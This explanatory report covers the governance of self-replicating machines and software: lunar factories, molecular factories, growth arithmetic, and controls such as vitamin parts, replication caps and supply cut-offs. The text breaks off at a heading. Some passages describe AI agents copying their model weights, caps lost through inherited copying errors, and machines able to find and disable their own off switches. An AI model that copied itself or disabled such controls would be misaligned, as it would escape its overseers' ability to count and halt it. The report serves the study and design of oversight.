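# Governing self-replicating autonomous systems: proposals, monitoring infrastructure and institutional preparation

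## What self-replicating systems are and why their numbers make oversight hard

A self-replicating system is a machine, factory or program that can produce a working copy of itself, given materials, energy or computing power. Each copy can do the same, so the population can grow exponentially with very little human labour. Engineers have proposed such systems since the 1950s, often for places where sending people is expensive. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) outlines a NASA lunar factory that would build duplicates of itself, which could then replicate further.

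The growth that makes these machines attractive also worries people. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, cites a warning in a 2016 study for the European Parliament that self-replicating robots "might prove difficult to control". It also cites the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 list with more than 3,800 signatories. Under Principle 22, AI systems should be subject to strict safety and control measures if they could improve or copy themselves in ways that rapidly increase their "quality or quantity".

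### Copying and ordinary automation

Some things spread without replicating in any interesting sense. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) give the example of red dye, which spreads throughout water but is not an organism. For the simplified grid worlds they study, they require a self-replicator to be at least a bounded pattern that changes over time and gives rise to any number of copies, each of which goes through the same changes. They also construct a grid world in which a pattern can carry out any computation but no pattern can replicate. Computing power alone is therefore not enough for replication, because the surroundings must also allow copying.

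Real machines also depend on their surroundings to replicate. *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of the same history, points out that copying always requires a suitable structure in a suitable environment. A virus, for example, uses its host's machinery. Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, used the word *Rahmen* (frame) for everything a replicator draws on from outside, such as raw materials, energy, information, tools and ready-made parts. A replicator with a smaller frame is more autonomous. The frame is useful to an overseer because someone other than the replicator may be able to withhold what is in it.

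*Self-Reproducing Machines* uses a stricter definition than the one above, requiring that a machine also collect and process its own raw materials. This would exclude every physical machine in operation in 2026. The looser definition includes partial replicators, which governments will encounter first.

An autonomous production system makes goods, machines or software with little or no human labour or step-by-step direction. Most such systems do not replicate. By 2004, IBM had a keyboard factory in Texas where no one touched the product during manufacture, but the factory did not build more factories. Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, defines self-replication as production in which the means of production is itself the product.

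Robots that build robots are hard to place on either side of that line. In January 1981, the Japanese firm Fanuc opened a plant where industrial robots made other robots almost without human intervention. The plant failed economically and closed, but Fanuc revived the idea in 1998 with a two-armed robot that assembled smaller robots. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) counts the new plant's robots as effectively self-replicating, given a supply of parts. That seems generous if the robots go to customers. A plant that makes 1,000 robots a year and sells them all will make 1,000 the next year, while a plant that uses its robots to build more robots will make more each year. Fanuc originally planned to increase output about fourfold in five years, partly by using its own robots. A factory can therefore go from ordinary automation to replication by changing where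 it sends its output, with no visible change in the machinery.

### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine replication in the late 1940s. His design has a constructor, which builds whatever machine its instructions describe; a copier, which duplicates the instructions without interpreting them; and a controller, which runs the other two in turn. The machine can replicate if its instructions describe all three parts. In the sequence that Freitas and Merkle set out, the controller first starts the copier, which duplicates the instructions, and then the constructor, which builds a second constructor, copier and controller and joins the new instructions to them. The machine thus uses its instructions twice, once as orders and once as something to duplicate. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of the history, explains that otherwise the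 instructions would have to contain a description of themselves, and so on without end. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways. If the instructions also describe some further machine, every copy of the replicator comes with one, which makes the replicator a general manufacturer.

Von Neumann's detailed version existed only as a pattern on a grid. The machine and its instructions needed about 200,000 cells, and the first computer implementation, somewhat simplified, appeared in 1995. On the grid, the machine could make new parts from nothing, and the design did not have to account for ore, fuel or repair. The need for these has held back physical replicators ever since.

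### Closure and vitamin parts

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and information that a self-replicating system can supply for itself. A hypothetical workshop robot with 100 parts might be able to make 96 of them and assemble all 100, which gives it a closure of 96 per cent for parts. The other four, a microchip, a camera sensor and two precision bearings, are called vitamin parts because the robot needs them but cannot make them, just as humans need vitamin C but must get it from food. The robot depends on a supplier for these parts, and the supplier can refuse to provide them.

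The figure of 96 per cent is plausible. Freitas and Merkle report preliminary studies of space manufacturing that put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent, though for factories that were not meant to replicate. The last few per cent are much harder. A machine that makes microchips weighs several tons and produces chips weighing a few ounces, a ratio of roughly 35,000 to one, so a replicator that made its own chips would have to copy the chip plant as well. The NASA team of 1980 found that every machine added to fill a gap has parts of its own, which the factory may not be able to make. A factory must also make enough of each part, and make them fast enough.

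Closure must also cover energy and information. A lunar factory with all the parts and power it needed could still stop if people on Earth stopped sending it commands.

A robot with 96 per cent closure is much easier to control than one with 100 per cent, though the two may look nearly the same, because it cannot reproduce if its chip supplier stops supplying it. An overseer could even count the chips instead of the robots. Unfortunately, there is a commercial incentive to reach full closure. Ninety-six per cent closure cuts the material that must be shipped to the Moon by a factor of 25, and whoever pays for the shipping will want to eliminate the rest.

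### Units that copy themselves and factories that grow

Replication comes in two forms, which the NASA team named unit replication and unit growth. In unit replication, a single machine makes another like itself, and both can then replicate, much as bacteria do. In unit growth, a population of specialized machines, such as furnaces, lathes, assembly arms and trucks, together makes more of every kind, so the factory grows even though no single machine can copy itself. Freitas and Merkle note that such a factory can expand to the limits of the available resources.

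The difference affects what an overseer should count. Self-copying units can scatter, so it is hard to find them all. A growing factory tends to stay in one place and is easy to find, but a register that lists each factory once would miss even a hundredfold expansion. Output, energy use or floor space would be better measures of a factory's growth. Inspecting its machines one at a time could also mislead, since no single machine can copy itself.

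### How fast the numbers grow

A population that doubles at a steady rate follows the formula

N = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where N0 is the number at the start, t is the time elapsed, and T is the doubling time, the time a population takes to become twice as large. For 1,000 machines that double every year, ten years gives

1,000 × 2^10 = 1,000 × 1,024 = 1,024,000 machines.

When the machines arrive matters more than the total. Half of them, 512,000, appear in the tenth year, so a register that is one year out of date lists only half the population. Inspection also falls behind. Suppose an inspectorate can examine 10,000 machines a year at the start, ten times the number that exist, and adds capacity for another 10,000 every year. After six years it can examine 70,000 machines a year, enough to cover the 64,000 that exist. A year later there are 128,000 machines but capacity to examine only 80,000,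 and the inspectorate never catches up.

Slowing replication limits the number of machines much more than destroying them does. If an authority finds and scraps 90 per cent of the machines, the population returns to its old size after 3.3 doubling times. If the doubling time is two years instead of one, 1,000 machines become 32,000 in ten years instead of about a million. A tight supply of vitamin parts, which the machines cannot make themselves, caps the number that can be added each year. If each new machine needs a special chip and the only supplier ships 5,000 a year, there can be at most 51,000 machines after ten years, however quickly each one could copy itself.

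The formula assumes that T stays constant, that nothing breaks down and that nothing runs out. Over fifty years it would turn 1,000 machines into more than a quintillion, which no supply of metal or electricity would allow. It therefore describes only early growth, before shortages slow it. This early period is what matters for governance, because the population is still small enough to inspect. How long it lasts depends on T, which for robot factories is only an estimate.

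### What exists in 2026

No machine builds a copy of itself from raw materials unaided. *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of the history already cited, calls a physical manufacturing replicator that gathers all its own materials "a distant dream", and that still seems true of hardware in 2026. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a five-module robot that picks up five loose modules of the same kind, folds them into a second robot of the same shape and separates from it. The modules come ready-made, with battery, motors and microcontroller inside, and a person steers the parent to each one. The team reports one successful run for this robot and one for a smaller three-module version, but has not yet tested whether the offspring can reproduce.

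3D printers can make some of their own parts. According to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), version 1 of the RepRap printer could print half of its plastic parts but none of its metal parts or electronics.

Software is much further along. An AI agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task over many steps using software tools. In tests, agents have made working copies of AI models by copying the file that holds a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, describes such copying as exact and needing few resources. Having a parent model train its offspring from scratch works badly so far. In Hintze's test with a small model of 0.6 billion parameters, producing one offspring took about two days on a rented high-end processor, and the offspring beat random guessing on benchmarks by roughly a third as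 much as its parent did.

In terms of closure, an AI model that copies its weights has almost all the information it needs but does not make its own chips or generate its own power. Copying the file may take little time, but every running copy needs processors, so in practice the doubling time is the time it takes to obtain more computing power. This need for processors is also a reason to expect large models to be visible. Hintze thinks covert spread of a current model would be easy to detect because of its size, but adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

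### Four questions for any replicating system

The same four questions apply to a lunar factory, a desktop printer and an AI agent.

1. Who holds authority over it? For an ordinary machine the answer usually starts with the buyer, but nobody buys a copy that another machine has made. The parent's owner, the owner of the site and the supplier of the parts may all have some claim. Control in practice can also differ from control in law. Zuse suggested keeping a replicator's control system outside the machine, and under that arrangement whoever runs the control system can stop the copying, whatever the title deeds say.

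2. How does anyone count the population and watch what it does? This takes monitoring infrastructure, meaning the shared registers, identifiers, sensors, logs and reporting channels by which an overseer knows what exists and what it is doing. Exact copies are a particular nuisance. Two identical weight files contain nothing to tell them apart, so any identifier has to come from outside the file.

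3. How does growth stop? An authority might cut off vitamin parts, power or computing, or it might require a replication cap, a limit on how many copies or generations may be made. A cap inside the machine has a weakness, because the copies inherit it and inheritance can fail. Hintze bred tiny language models whose output included a line of code that made random changes to their offspring. In 12 of the 100 populations with the highest rate of change, copying errors disabled that line, and the copies without it took over because their offspring no longer broke. The line was no safety limit and the models were minute. Still, a copy that lost its cap would also tend to leave more descendants. Exact copying guards against such accidents, though not against a person who edits the cap out.

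4. What must exist beforehand? If the doubling time is one year and a new law takes three, the law arrives to find eight times as many machines as when the drafting began. If the doubling time is one week and the response takes thirteen, the factor is 8,192. A register, a supplier's duty to refuse and a legal power to halt production are all far easier to set up while there are a thousand machines, or none.

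## The self-replicating lunar factory and limits built into machines

Engineers have designed the self-replicating lunar factory in unusual detail, down to the mass of its paving robots, though nobody has built one. The designs include several limits on copying that anyone can test on paper, from a counter in the machine's memory to a supply of salt that comes only from Earth.

### NASA's factory of 1980

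In September 1979 Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, told an audience in San Francisco that 100 tons of machinery on the Moon could copy itself for 20 years and then make 20 billion pounds of aluminium a year. Earlier that year a NASA working group had estimated that making a million tons of solar cells, also starting with 100 tons of machinery, would take 6,000 years with ordinary machinery and less than 20 with machinery that replicates. Freitas and Merkle recount that the leaders of NASA's 1980 summer study still planned to avoid full self-replication because it was too controversial, until Frosch came in person and insisted that they include it. Four participants then formed a separate team, whose work came to dominate the published study, NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982).

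The team's factory starts as a 100-ton seed, roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions. Robots unpack it, melt soil into paving slabs with focused sunlight, and set up chemical, fabrication and assembly plants under a roof of solar cells. After a year the factory is a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around it, which the plants turn into metal, basalt and electronic parts. The factory makes 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one more seed. Once it reaches a planned size, it switches to useful products such as oxygen, solar cells and robots. It could also build new seeds and send them to distant sites.

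The team calculated growth in two ways. If each factory builds only its own copy, the number of factories doubles every year. If all the factories work together on each new one, it is finished sooner and joins the work sooner, so the number multiplies by at most about 2.7 each year. After 18 working years, doubling gives 131,072 factories with an output of 13 million tons a year. Pooled work gives about 37 million factories and 3.7 billion tons, which the team compared with humanity's yearly industrial output. Because one factory alone takes a year to copy itself in either case, an overseer who knew that figure but not how the factories shared their work could misjudge their number after 18 years by a factor of about 280.

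The team also sketched fields of factories in which each unit builds three copies and then switches to production. With a limit of three generations, the field stops growing at 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units. By Freitas and Merkle's formula, this takes nine cycles if each unit builds its copies one after another. Without the generation limit, there would be 326 units after nine cycles, and the number would keep growing by about 84 per cent a cycle, compared with 100 per cent if each unit could build any number of copies. Limiting each unit to three copies therefore hardly slows growth, and only the generation limit stops it.

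### Keeping people in control

For large factories, NASA's team proposed two controls. The first was a replication cap in the instructions that each factory passes to its offspring. The instructions contain a set number of marks, each generation crosses one off, and copying stops when none are left. The second was a signal from Earth, on a reserved channel, that could cut the main power of one factory, a group or all of them. The team expected cutting the power to be fairly easy because a factory generates its power centrally, unlike a living body, in which every cell generates its own. But both controls depend on accurate copying, and a factory that inherits a faulty receiver will not respond to the signal.

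The team was less confident about machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, which it thought people might be unable to control once there were many. It considered machines that become unable to replicate when crowded, and predator machines that take others apart. It argued that a steady supply of predators could contain an exponentially growing population if destruction was much faster than copying. This works only if the predators start early. Otherwise the population outgrows them, as it would outgrow an inspectorate whose capacity grows steadily.

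The team then asked how sophisticated a machine must be to find and disable an off switch inside itself. It listed four necessary abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware. A machine that lacked any one of these probably could not disable the switch. This gives designers a useful test, but the lunar factory might have three of the four abilities. It has to repair itself, which takes inspection and rebuilding, and the team thought a machine able to replicate in unstructured surroundings would probably also do some of its own programming. The main safeguard left is a lack of concept formation. Hiding the switch would not help much, because Richard Laing, one of the four team members, had already shown that a machine could in principle replicate by examining its own body, without a stored description.

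Ownership was another difficulty. If one country leased a factory from another and grew offspring on its own soil, the lessor might demand the offspring back, or let the lessee keep them and pay royalties. A few generations of such deals would be hard to untangle. A manufacturer could instead sell infertile "mule" factories that lack some vital element. The team expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore their fertility, and doubted that any government or company could contain the technology for long. It had little time for these questions and offered them as topics for further study. NASA's next leadership did not fund the plan.

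### Six layers of denial

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has since taken up the idea with a smaller machine. In a lecture for NASA, *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread through the Solar System* (Ellery, 2021), he estimated that landing one 10-tonne factory on the Moon would cost $7.5 billion and projected more than 1.5 million factories within 13 generations, or about $4,700 per factory. At 10 tonnes, his machine is at the upper edge of the weight range that worried the NASA team.

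The hardware is at an early stage. Ellery's group has 3D-printed electric motors, but by 2022 it had not printed working computer components. *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports a laboratory process that turns imitation lunar soil into aluminium wire for 3D printing.

With the Dutch computer scientist A. E. Eiben, Ellery proposed a set of safeguards modelled on the Royal Navy's layered air defences. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), list six:

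- **Central manufacture:** one plant makes all the machines, which do not replicate themselves.
- **Salt:** the machines need sodium chloride, which comes only from Earth.
- **Scarce metals:** tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium come only from a central supply at the lunar south pole.
- **Fixed neural weights:** the machines' control networks cannot learn on the job.
- **No transmission between machines:** they can receive messages but cannot pool their computing power.
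- **Error correction:** each copy of the instructions is so accurate that the machines barely evolve.

Ellery and Eiben reject central manufacturing as impractical because it gives up exponential growth. They rely mainly on the two supply cut-offs and error correction. The Foresight Guidelines for molecular factories contain similar safeguards.

### Why a missing supply stops copying

The machines use salt mainly as a chemical reagent. They react it with nitric acid to make hydrochloric acid, which breaks lunar minerals down into silica and aluminium compounds. They also use it to make calcium chloride, which they melt to form the bath for an electrical process that strips the oxygen from metal ores. Without salt, the machines cannot renew that bath or make clear glass, silicone plastics or the aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnets for the motors they need to build anything.

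The scarce metals matter most for computing. A lunar factory could not easily make microchips, so Ellery and Eiben use vacuum tubes, which need a tungsten part to emit electrons and nickel parts to collect and control them. The same group of metals goes into tool steel, magnets and light sensors. Without them, a machine would have no control circuits, motors or hard cutting tools.

Either cut-off would halt replication before it halted existing factories. The chemistry regenerates much of its salt, so a working factory could probably run for some time on its existing supply, but each new factory would need its own stock. Stockpiling could delay the effect. If the machines had saved enough salt to equip as many factories as already existed, the population could still double after the last delivery. To prevent this, the supplier would have to limit each delivery to what the next batch of factories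 needed.

Salt is also less scarce on the Moon than the scheme suggests. According to NASA's figures, soil from the lunar plains is 0.29 per cent sodium and contains 25.6 parts per million of chlorine. The NASA factory would need to process about 45 tons of soil for every ton of output to obtain all its elements locally, or 4,500 tons for a new seed. That much soil contains about 13 tons of sodium and 115 kilograms of chlorine. Extracting the chlorine would take extra equipment, but a factory that recycled it well might not need much. Withholding salt would make copying harder without necessarily preventing it. Tungsten and selenium would be better materials to withhold, since the same soil holds only about 1.5 kilograms of each. A factory that needed more would have to find another deposit of asteroid metal.

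Better engineering would weaken these controls. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a lunar industry that recycles all its reagents and, with asteroid material added, achieves full physical closure. It would be powered by nuclear fission using lunar resources. Such an industry would need little or nothing from Earth, so withholding fuel would not stop it. Ellery and Eiben themselves note that the salt cut-off would not work on Mars.

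They also warn that supply hubs become traffic bottlenecks as the machines multiply. In Ellery's plan, the thirteenth generation adds about 1.06 million machines. If each needed 10 kilograms of salt, an illustrative figure, Earth would have to send more than 10,000 tonnes for that generation, about a thousand times the mass of the original factory. An overseer would welcome the bottleneck, as with any tight supply of vitamin parts, but the operator will see it as lost production and want more hubs, each of which an authority would have to control.

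### Preventing learning and evolution

The machines' control networks are electronic circuits. Engineers train the networks to set their connection strengths, or weights, before a machine prints the circuits. If the weights stay fixed, the machine behaves as it did when its designers tested it. But printed circuits vary slightly and may need adjustment before they work. Ellery and Eiben admit this is a quandary, because a mechanism that adjusts the weights could also let the machine learn.

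The ban on transmission applies to messages between machines. Extending it to messages sent to Earth would make monitoring harder, because the machines could not report their numbers or condition and an overseer would have to count them from orbit or from supply records.

Error correction works by adding redundancy. A machine might store each instruction five times and follow the majority, or add check digits that let it find and repair damaged passages. Space systems routinely achieve one error per billion bits, and Ellery and Eiben would like one per million billion. If the instructions run to a billion bits, each new machine has one new error on average at the routine rate. The better rate would produce one or two new errors in total across a population of 1.59 million machines, and about 282,000 across a population of 282 billion, which is large enough to spread across the galaxy.

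A single error could be enough if it made a machine neglect its other work to copy itself, as the NASA team warned. Error correction therefore works best while a cap keeps the population small, and it must also prevent the cap from being miscopied. Ellery and Eiben do not expect to prevent evolution altogether. They are also sceptical of letting machines learn or evolve within limits, arguing that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it gives an illusion of safety.

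### A counter that loses a cell at each copying

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) adds a replication cap modelled on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten when a cell divides. Ellery would store the machine's instructions in magnetic core memory, an array of small magnetic rings that each hold one bit. It withstands radiation well and flew in the Apollo spacecraft, but it is bulky. NASA's team estimated that it would need 272 billion bits to describe its seed. At the density of 1960s core memory, about a million bits per cubic metre, these would fill 272,000 cubic metres, so Ellery's machine would need much shorter instructions or much denser memory.

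A tail of blank memory cells is attached to the instructions, one for each permitted round of copying. Each round has four steps:

1. The parent physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets the number of offspring for the round, normally two.
3. The parent builds the offspring's blank hardware, including a tail of the new, shorter length.
4. The parent copies its instructions into the offspring's memory.

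The parent survives the copying and could produce offspring forever if it didn't lose a cell. Ellery prefers removing a cell to lowering a number in software because he considers physical removal more robust.

With two offspring per round, every machine becomes three: itself and two copies. A tail of 13 cells therefore allows

3^13 = 1,594,323 machines,

which matches Ellery's figure of about 1.5 million. For exploring the galaxy he gives 24 generations and 424 billion machines, but 3^24 is only about 282 billion. The larger number is the sum 3 + 3^2 + ... + 3^24, which is about 423.6 billion. Ellery and Eiben had used this kind of sum in 2019. It adds together the populations at the end of every generation and so counts a surviving machine again in each one. The error would matter in a licence. For 13 generations the sum comes to about 2.39 million, so a limit based on it would permit almost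 800,000 more machines than the counter does.

The second counter is the weak point. If it fails and the round never ends, a machine can keep building offspring after removing only one cell. The tail still limits the line of descent to 13 generations, but each machine can now have any number of offspring. Suppose that every copy inherits the fault and each machine builds one offspring at a time. Machines without the fault, working in step, would take 26 building periods to reach their limit of 1.59 million. After the same time, there would be about 39 million faulty machines, and they would still be multiplying. Ellery compares this failure to cancer.

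One remedy is to drop the second counter. Ellery considers the tail reliable when each round produces only one offspring. A tail of 21 cells would then allow 2^21, or about 2.1 million, machines. If machines build their offspring one at a time, reaching that number takes 21 building periods, fewer than the 26 needed with two offspring per round. The second counter saves time only if a machine can build two copies at once.

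Ellery answers this problem with a further safeguard, a computer virus stored in the machine's memory. If the machine starts on a third offspring in one round, the virus overwrites the stored network weights with useless ones, so that the machine can no longer replicate. But the virus would need its own count of offspring, because it may never start if it relies on the counter that has just failed.

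Physically removing cells also protects less than it seems to. The parent's tail gets shorter, but the offspring's tail is new, and its length depends on the parent building it correctly. A machine that can make memory cells can make extra ones, by mistake or because someone has changed its instructions. The counter protects less well against the operator than against accidents, because the operator would have a reason to change the instructions. One more cell triples the final population and cuts the landing cost per machine from about $4,700 to under $1,600.

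### Who would control the supplies

Supplies that come from outside the machine avoid some of these problems, provided that someone is willing and able to withhold them. Ellery and Eiben describe one cut-off as controlled from Earth and the other from the Moon, but do not name an authority for either. Salt is cheap and plentiful on Earth, so whoever can land cargo on the Moon would control the supply. If three countries can do that, all three must refuse to send salt, because a shipment from any one of them would restart copying.

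The company that operates a lunar factory might also supply it. *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Musk told investors about the plans in August 2026. Robots would do much of the construction and help to expand manufacturing, according to The Indian Express' *SpaceX plans to build factories on the Moon, says Elon Musk* (2026), though the company has not given detailed plans for them. The products it has named are satellite parts, solar panels and radiators, so this is not yet a plan for replication. But SpaceX would own both the factories and the rockets that supply them. If the factories began to copy themselves, the company able to withhold supplies would also profit from the growth.

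A central supply is also a target. NASA's team worried that an unfriendly power might send false signals to a lunar complex or introduce foreign machines into it. Whoever seized the polar metal supply could hold the whole industry to ransom. Even a legitimate authority might hesitate to stop deliveries once people on Earth depended on the factories' output, and the team drew a comparison with the Social Security Administration, asking whether anyone could still "unplug" it.

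### What space law covers

The main space treaties date from the 1960s and 1970s and deal mostly with objects that people launch. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. This duty applies to the activity as a whole, so it probably extends to every copy that a company's factory makes.

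The rules for individual objects fit self-replicating machines less well. The state that registers a launched object keeps jurisdiction over it, and being on the Moon does not change who owns it. The treaty's wording on ownership includes objects constructed on the Moon, but it is unclear whether this covers a machine made entirely from lunar soil, which nobody launched. The Liability Convention of 1972 has a similar gap because it makes the launching state liable, and for damage on the Moon only if that state was at fault. The Registration Convention, adopted in 1974, requires states to register the objects they launch, so a state could comply fully by registering one factory, even if that factory had produced a million copies on the Moon.

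The law also limits who could control the metals. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim any part of the Moon and guarantees free access to all areas, so no government could lawfully annex the polar deposits to keep others from mining them. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls lunar resources the common heritage of mankind and provides for international rules on their use, which could cover supplying replicators. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the agreement. NASA's team foresaw that other countries might regard an American replicating factory as an attempt to seize that common heritage.

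National licensing is the most practical route under existing law, because states must already authorise what their companies do in space. Before an operator launches the first seed, a government could require it to register every copy, accept a limit on the number of generations and leave deliveries of salt and tungsten to an independent supplier. These conditions would bind only companies under that government's jurisdiction, so other countries able to land cargo on the Moon would have to adopt them too.

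## Rules proposed for molecular factories before any existed

Molecular manufacturing would build products by placing molecules one at a time, using machines too small to see. Nobody has built a molecular factory, but people began proposing rules for one decades ago, largely because of a warning from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. His 1986 book described tiny machines that could assemble many kinds of product, including copies of themselves. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he wrote that if some escaped and could feed on living things, they might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as grey goo.

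Three plans from around 2000 addressed the danger of molecular factories before any had been built. The Foresight Guidelines called for safeguards in the design of every machine. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology proposed sealed factories under a world authority, and the researcher Robert Freitas proposed using satellites to look for the heat that runaway replicators would give off.

### Safeguards in the machine's design

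The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology, drafted its Guidelines after a workshop in February 1999 and published them in June 2000. Their central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Developers would comply mainly by making each machine depend on something not found in nature.

A molecular factory could be designed to need an artificial fuel or "vitamin". Ellery's lunar machines would depend on salt and scarce metals, which the Moon has in small amounts, but an artificial vitamin would exist only where someone made it, so an escaped factory would run out and stop. However, a factory able to build a wide range of molecules might be able to make its own vitamin, so the supplier would have to keep the recipe from the factory's users.

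A machine could also receive its instructions from outside. In a broadcast architecture, the machine carries no blueprint and a transmitter sends it each building step, so copying stops when the transmission stops. This is safer than the off switch that NASA's team proposed for lunar factories, because a machine whose receiver breaks cannot build anything. But whoever holds the transmitter and its codes controls every machine in range.

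Machines that do carry a blueprint would store it encrypted, so that any copying error turns the whole blueprint into nonsense. A machine that inherited such an error could not build offspring, and the mutation would spread no further. Ellery's error correction, by contrast, repairs mistakes. Encryption works this way only with a carefully chosen cipher, because in many common ones a single error spoils only a short stretch of text. It also does little against deliberate changes, because the machine must hold a key to read its own blueprint, and someone who extracted the key could edit the blueprint and encrypt it again.

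Foresight also hoped encryption would discourage piracy. Freitas and Merkle report that the physicist Freeman Dyson found the use of encryption against hijacking the most interesting idea in the Guidelines, and that he wondered whether living cells had evolved something similar to keep out viruses. A related safeguard routes control signals through the whole machine, so that a stolen or broken-off part does not work on its own.

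The Guidelines also call for audit trails, so that investigators can trace a stray machine to its source, and for termination dates, after which a machine stops working. Fast copying weakens both. Drexler estimated that a molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. At that rate, one machine could become a billion in a little over eight hours, adding a billion entries to the log. A termination date one day away would allow 86 doublings if no resource ran short. The date must also be the same for all descendants, because if each copy gets a fresh lifespan, it can reproduce before it expires and the population keeps growing.

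Foresight suggested cheaper insurance as an incentive for organisations to certify their compliance. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had made grey goo a public worry with a magazine article in April 2000. Foresight invited him to discuss a draft the next month, and he proposed requiring developers to carry insurance. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect laboratories. But no insurer could pay for the loss of the biosphere, so premiums would reflect only smaller accidents.

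### Why Foresight did not ask for a ban

Foresight's group endorsed no treaty. It argued that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. Voluntary rules have the same gap, since they bind only the people who accept them. The argument for them is that law-abiding developers would stay ahead of the others and could build defences. That argument depends on defence being feasible. If one escaped replicator could do its damage before anyone responded, having mostly responsible developers would not help much.

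Freitas and Merkle make the same case against blocking research, and cite an example from Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who took part in the workshop. Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and Reynolds says that as a result German missiles later hit London "rather than the other way around". The example is weak evidence, because almost 70 years separate the two events and the missiles came from a large military programme that private British experiments could hardly have matched or prevented.

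A better precedent is the rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in the 1970s for experiments with recombinant DNA. Privately funded laboratories voluntarily submitted their plans for review, and the NIH relaxed the rules as experience accumulated. Dyson thought the Foresight Guidelines "a bit too cautious" and expected them to be relaxed in the same way. But the NIH was regulating experiments that biologists were already doing, and it funded many of them. Foresight had no grants it could withhold to enforce its guidelines, and there were no experiments yet to show how the guidelines should change.

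### From the House bill to the law

Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil testified to the House Science Committee in April 2003. Witnesses at the hearing listed self-replicating systems among the dangers of nanotechnology, but expected them only well into the future. According to Freitas and Merkle, the wording of an amendment to the House's nanotechnology bill then drew on the Guidelines. The House passed the bill in May by 405 votes to 19, according to the NIH.

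The bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible and, if so, when it might reach commercial scale. It also called for a safety study within six years to assess whether standards were needed for self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption, defensive technologies and the distribution of molecular manufacturing.

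Congress changed both studies in the final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which took effect on 3 December 2003. It narrowed the feasibility study to "molecular self-assembly", which usually means that molecules join into a structure without a machine placing them. Scientists had already demonstrated self-assembly, and Reynolds compared the new study to asking whether integrated circuits were feasible.

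The law kept the safety study in a separate clause, although Freitas and Merkle mistakenly write that it called only for the self-assembly study. The clause still covered self-replicating machines, their release, encryption and defences, and it brought the deadline forward to June 2005. The most important item dropped was the one on distributing molecular manufacturing, which came closest to Foresight's rule on access. Foresight wanted to leave most finished products unrestricted but reserve the means of developing them for people who had agreed to the Guidelines.

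The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, held a workshop on responsible development in March 2005 as part of the review that became *A Matter of Size* (2006). The review committee described responsible development as balancing a technology's benefits and harms, which is much less specific than requiring audit trails and termination dates.

The law also authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years, but made none of it conditional on rules about replication. James Von Ehr had suggested such a condition in 2000. He headed Zyvex, a nanotechnology company and the first corporate supporter of the Guidelines, and he wanted grant-making agencies, even military ones, to require a pledge to follow the Guidelines before funding advanced work. Researchers would then have had to accept Foresight's rules to get this funding, as biologists had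 to accept the NIH's rules to get NIH grants.

### A sealed factory under one administrator

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small non-profit group in New York, expected the main trouble to come from users. Its research director, Chris Phoenix, published an 84-page design for a tabletop factory in which many tiny fabricators make small parts and join them into larger ones. The fabricators would be fixed in place and would do nothing if removed. Phoenix said that every aspect of the design was within reach of existing engineering except the fabricator mechanism, which nobody has built.

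The Center proposed to seal these factories and put them under a central authority that would decide what they could make. Owners could still invent things, using design software that limited what the finished products could do. The software might let a user arrange approved building blocks into a new kind of chair or pump but offer no way to specify an explosive. Some current restrictions on 3D printers also work through software.

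In *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, Mike Treder, the Center's executive director, said that each factory could make 10,000 more "pretty quickly". He added that the factories couldn't "run amok", but that the people using them might.

An authority would take much longer to set up. It would have to let people invent things and give them away, protect commercial interests such as patents, and deal with security threats that cross borders. Treder estimated in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT* that creating it might take as long as twenty years, and warned that the technology could arrive sooner. He concluded that work on the authority had to begin before the technology existed.

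The twenty-year figure was a rough guess, and starting that early is expensive if the forecast is wrong. If governments had started in 2004 and taken twenty years, the authority would have opened in 2024 with no molecular factories to oversee.

A single administrator would also hold enormous power. If most goods came from these factories, whoever approved the designs could stop a rival company, a political movement or a country from making what it needed. An attacker who broke into the approval system would gain the same power. Several bodies could share the decision, but each could then delay products that people wanted, and delays would drive some users to illegal factories.

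Illegal factories would be hard to suppress. The more the authority restricted the legal machines, the more an unrestricted one would be worth, and it could make copies of itself for other buyers. Controlling feedstock would help little, because the factories would run on carbon, which is available everywhere. The authority would need to find nearly every illegal factory, because its opponents would need only one.

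### Looking for heat

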